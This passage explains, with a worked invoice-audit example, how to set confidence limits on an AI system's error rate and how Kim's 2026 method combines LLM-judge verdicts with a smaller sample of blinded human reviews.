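The auditor also needs an upper limit on the total number of bad invoices. For 95 percent confidence, the auditor can calculate a limit for each group at 97.5 percent confidence and add the two. The limits are 66.9 percent of the flagged invoices and 2.9 percent of the cleared ones. Together that is about 9,600 bad invoices, or 4.8 percent of the population, which just passes at a tolerable rate of 5 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cleared group, where one more bad invoice in the sample would add about 650 to the estimate and make the population fail.

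The rate at which the system and the reviewers agree would be a poor substitute for this calculation. In the example, the system judges 97.8 percent of the invoices correctly, but a program that cleared every invoice without reading it would judge 97.2 percent correctly.

The people who re-examine the records should not know the system's verdicts. When clinicians checked the scribe census, Fox and colleagues mixed the confirmed failures with 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and removed the labels. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine failures. They may have tended to accept whatever they were shown, and the 13 were not a random sample of all rejections. Still, someone who checked only the confirmed failures would have concluded that the AI reviewers were almost always right.

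### How many human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the common practice of comparing an AI judge with experts on a convenient set of cases and, if they agree enough, using the AI judge alone. Agreement can vary greatly between questions. In one study Kim cites, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

Kim proposes estimating what human reviewers would find across all the records, and using the AI verdicts to make that estimate more precise. The calculation starts from the AI system's rate and corrects it using the differences between the AI and human verdicts in the human sample. In the invoice example, the auditor starts from 3 percent, subtracts 1.2 points for false alarms and adds 0.97 for misses, which again gives 2.8 percent. This works even if the AI verdicts are poor, because the auditor controls how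 the human sample is drawn. As in the method of Shekhar and colleagues, poor verdicts save less human work.

The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between the AI and human verdicts. If people would need to review n* records without any help, and the AI system reviews N records, Kim's formula gives this number of human reviews:

n = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human reviews needs only 65 if R² is 0.7 and the AI system rates 2,000 items. As the system rates more items, the number of human reviews needed approaches 200 × (1 − R²), or 60, so rating millions more would save only five more reviews.

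In the invoice example R² is only about 0.38, because the system misses a third of the bad invoices and two in five of its flags are wrong. If people re-examined 500 invoices drawn at random from the whole list, they would get about the same precision as from 800 without the AI system. However many invoices the system read, people would need to re-examine at least 62 percent as many as they would without it for the same precision.

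The auditor can get a more precise estimate by choosing how many records to draw from each group. Kim recommends fewer human reviews where the AI verdicts are reliable, although in the examples this saved at most 12.9 percent. For the invoices, drawing about 65 flagged and 435 cleared, instead of 200 and 300, would reduce the standard error by about an eighth. But the auditor needs a pilot sample to estimate the best split and R². If the pilot makes the system look better than it is, the main sample will be too small.

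Kim's method also treats the human verdict as correct. If the reviewers only reread the PDF that the AI system read, both will miss a good forgery, so the auditor should ask suppliers for their own copies of the cleared invoices. Even if suppliers confirmed 60 cleared invoices drawn at random, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence would still be more than 9,000 false invoices among those the system cleared.
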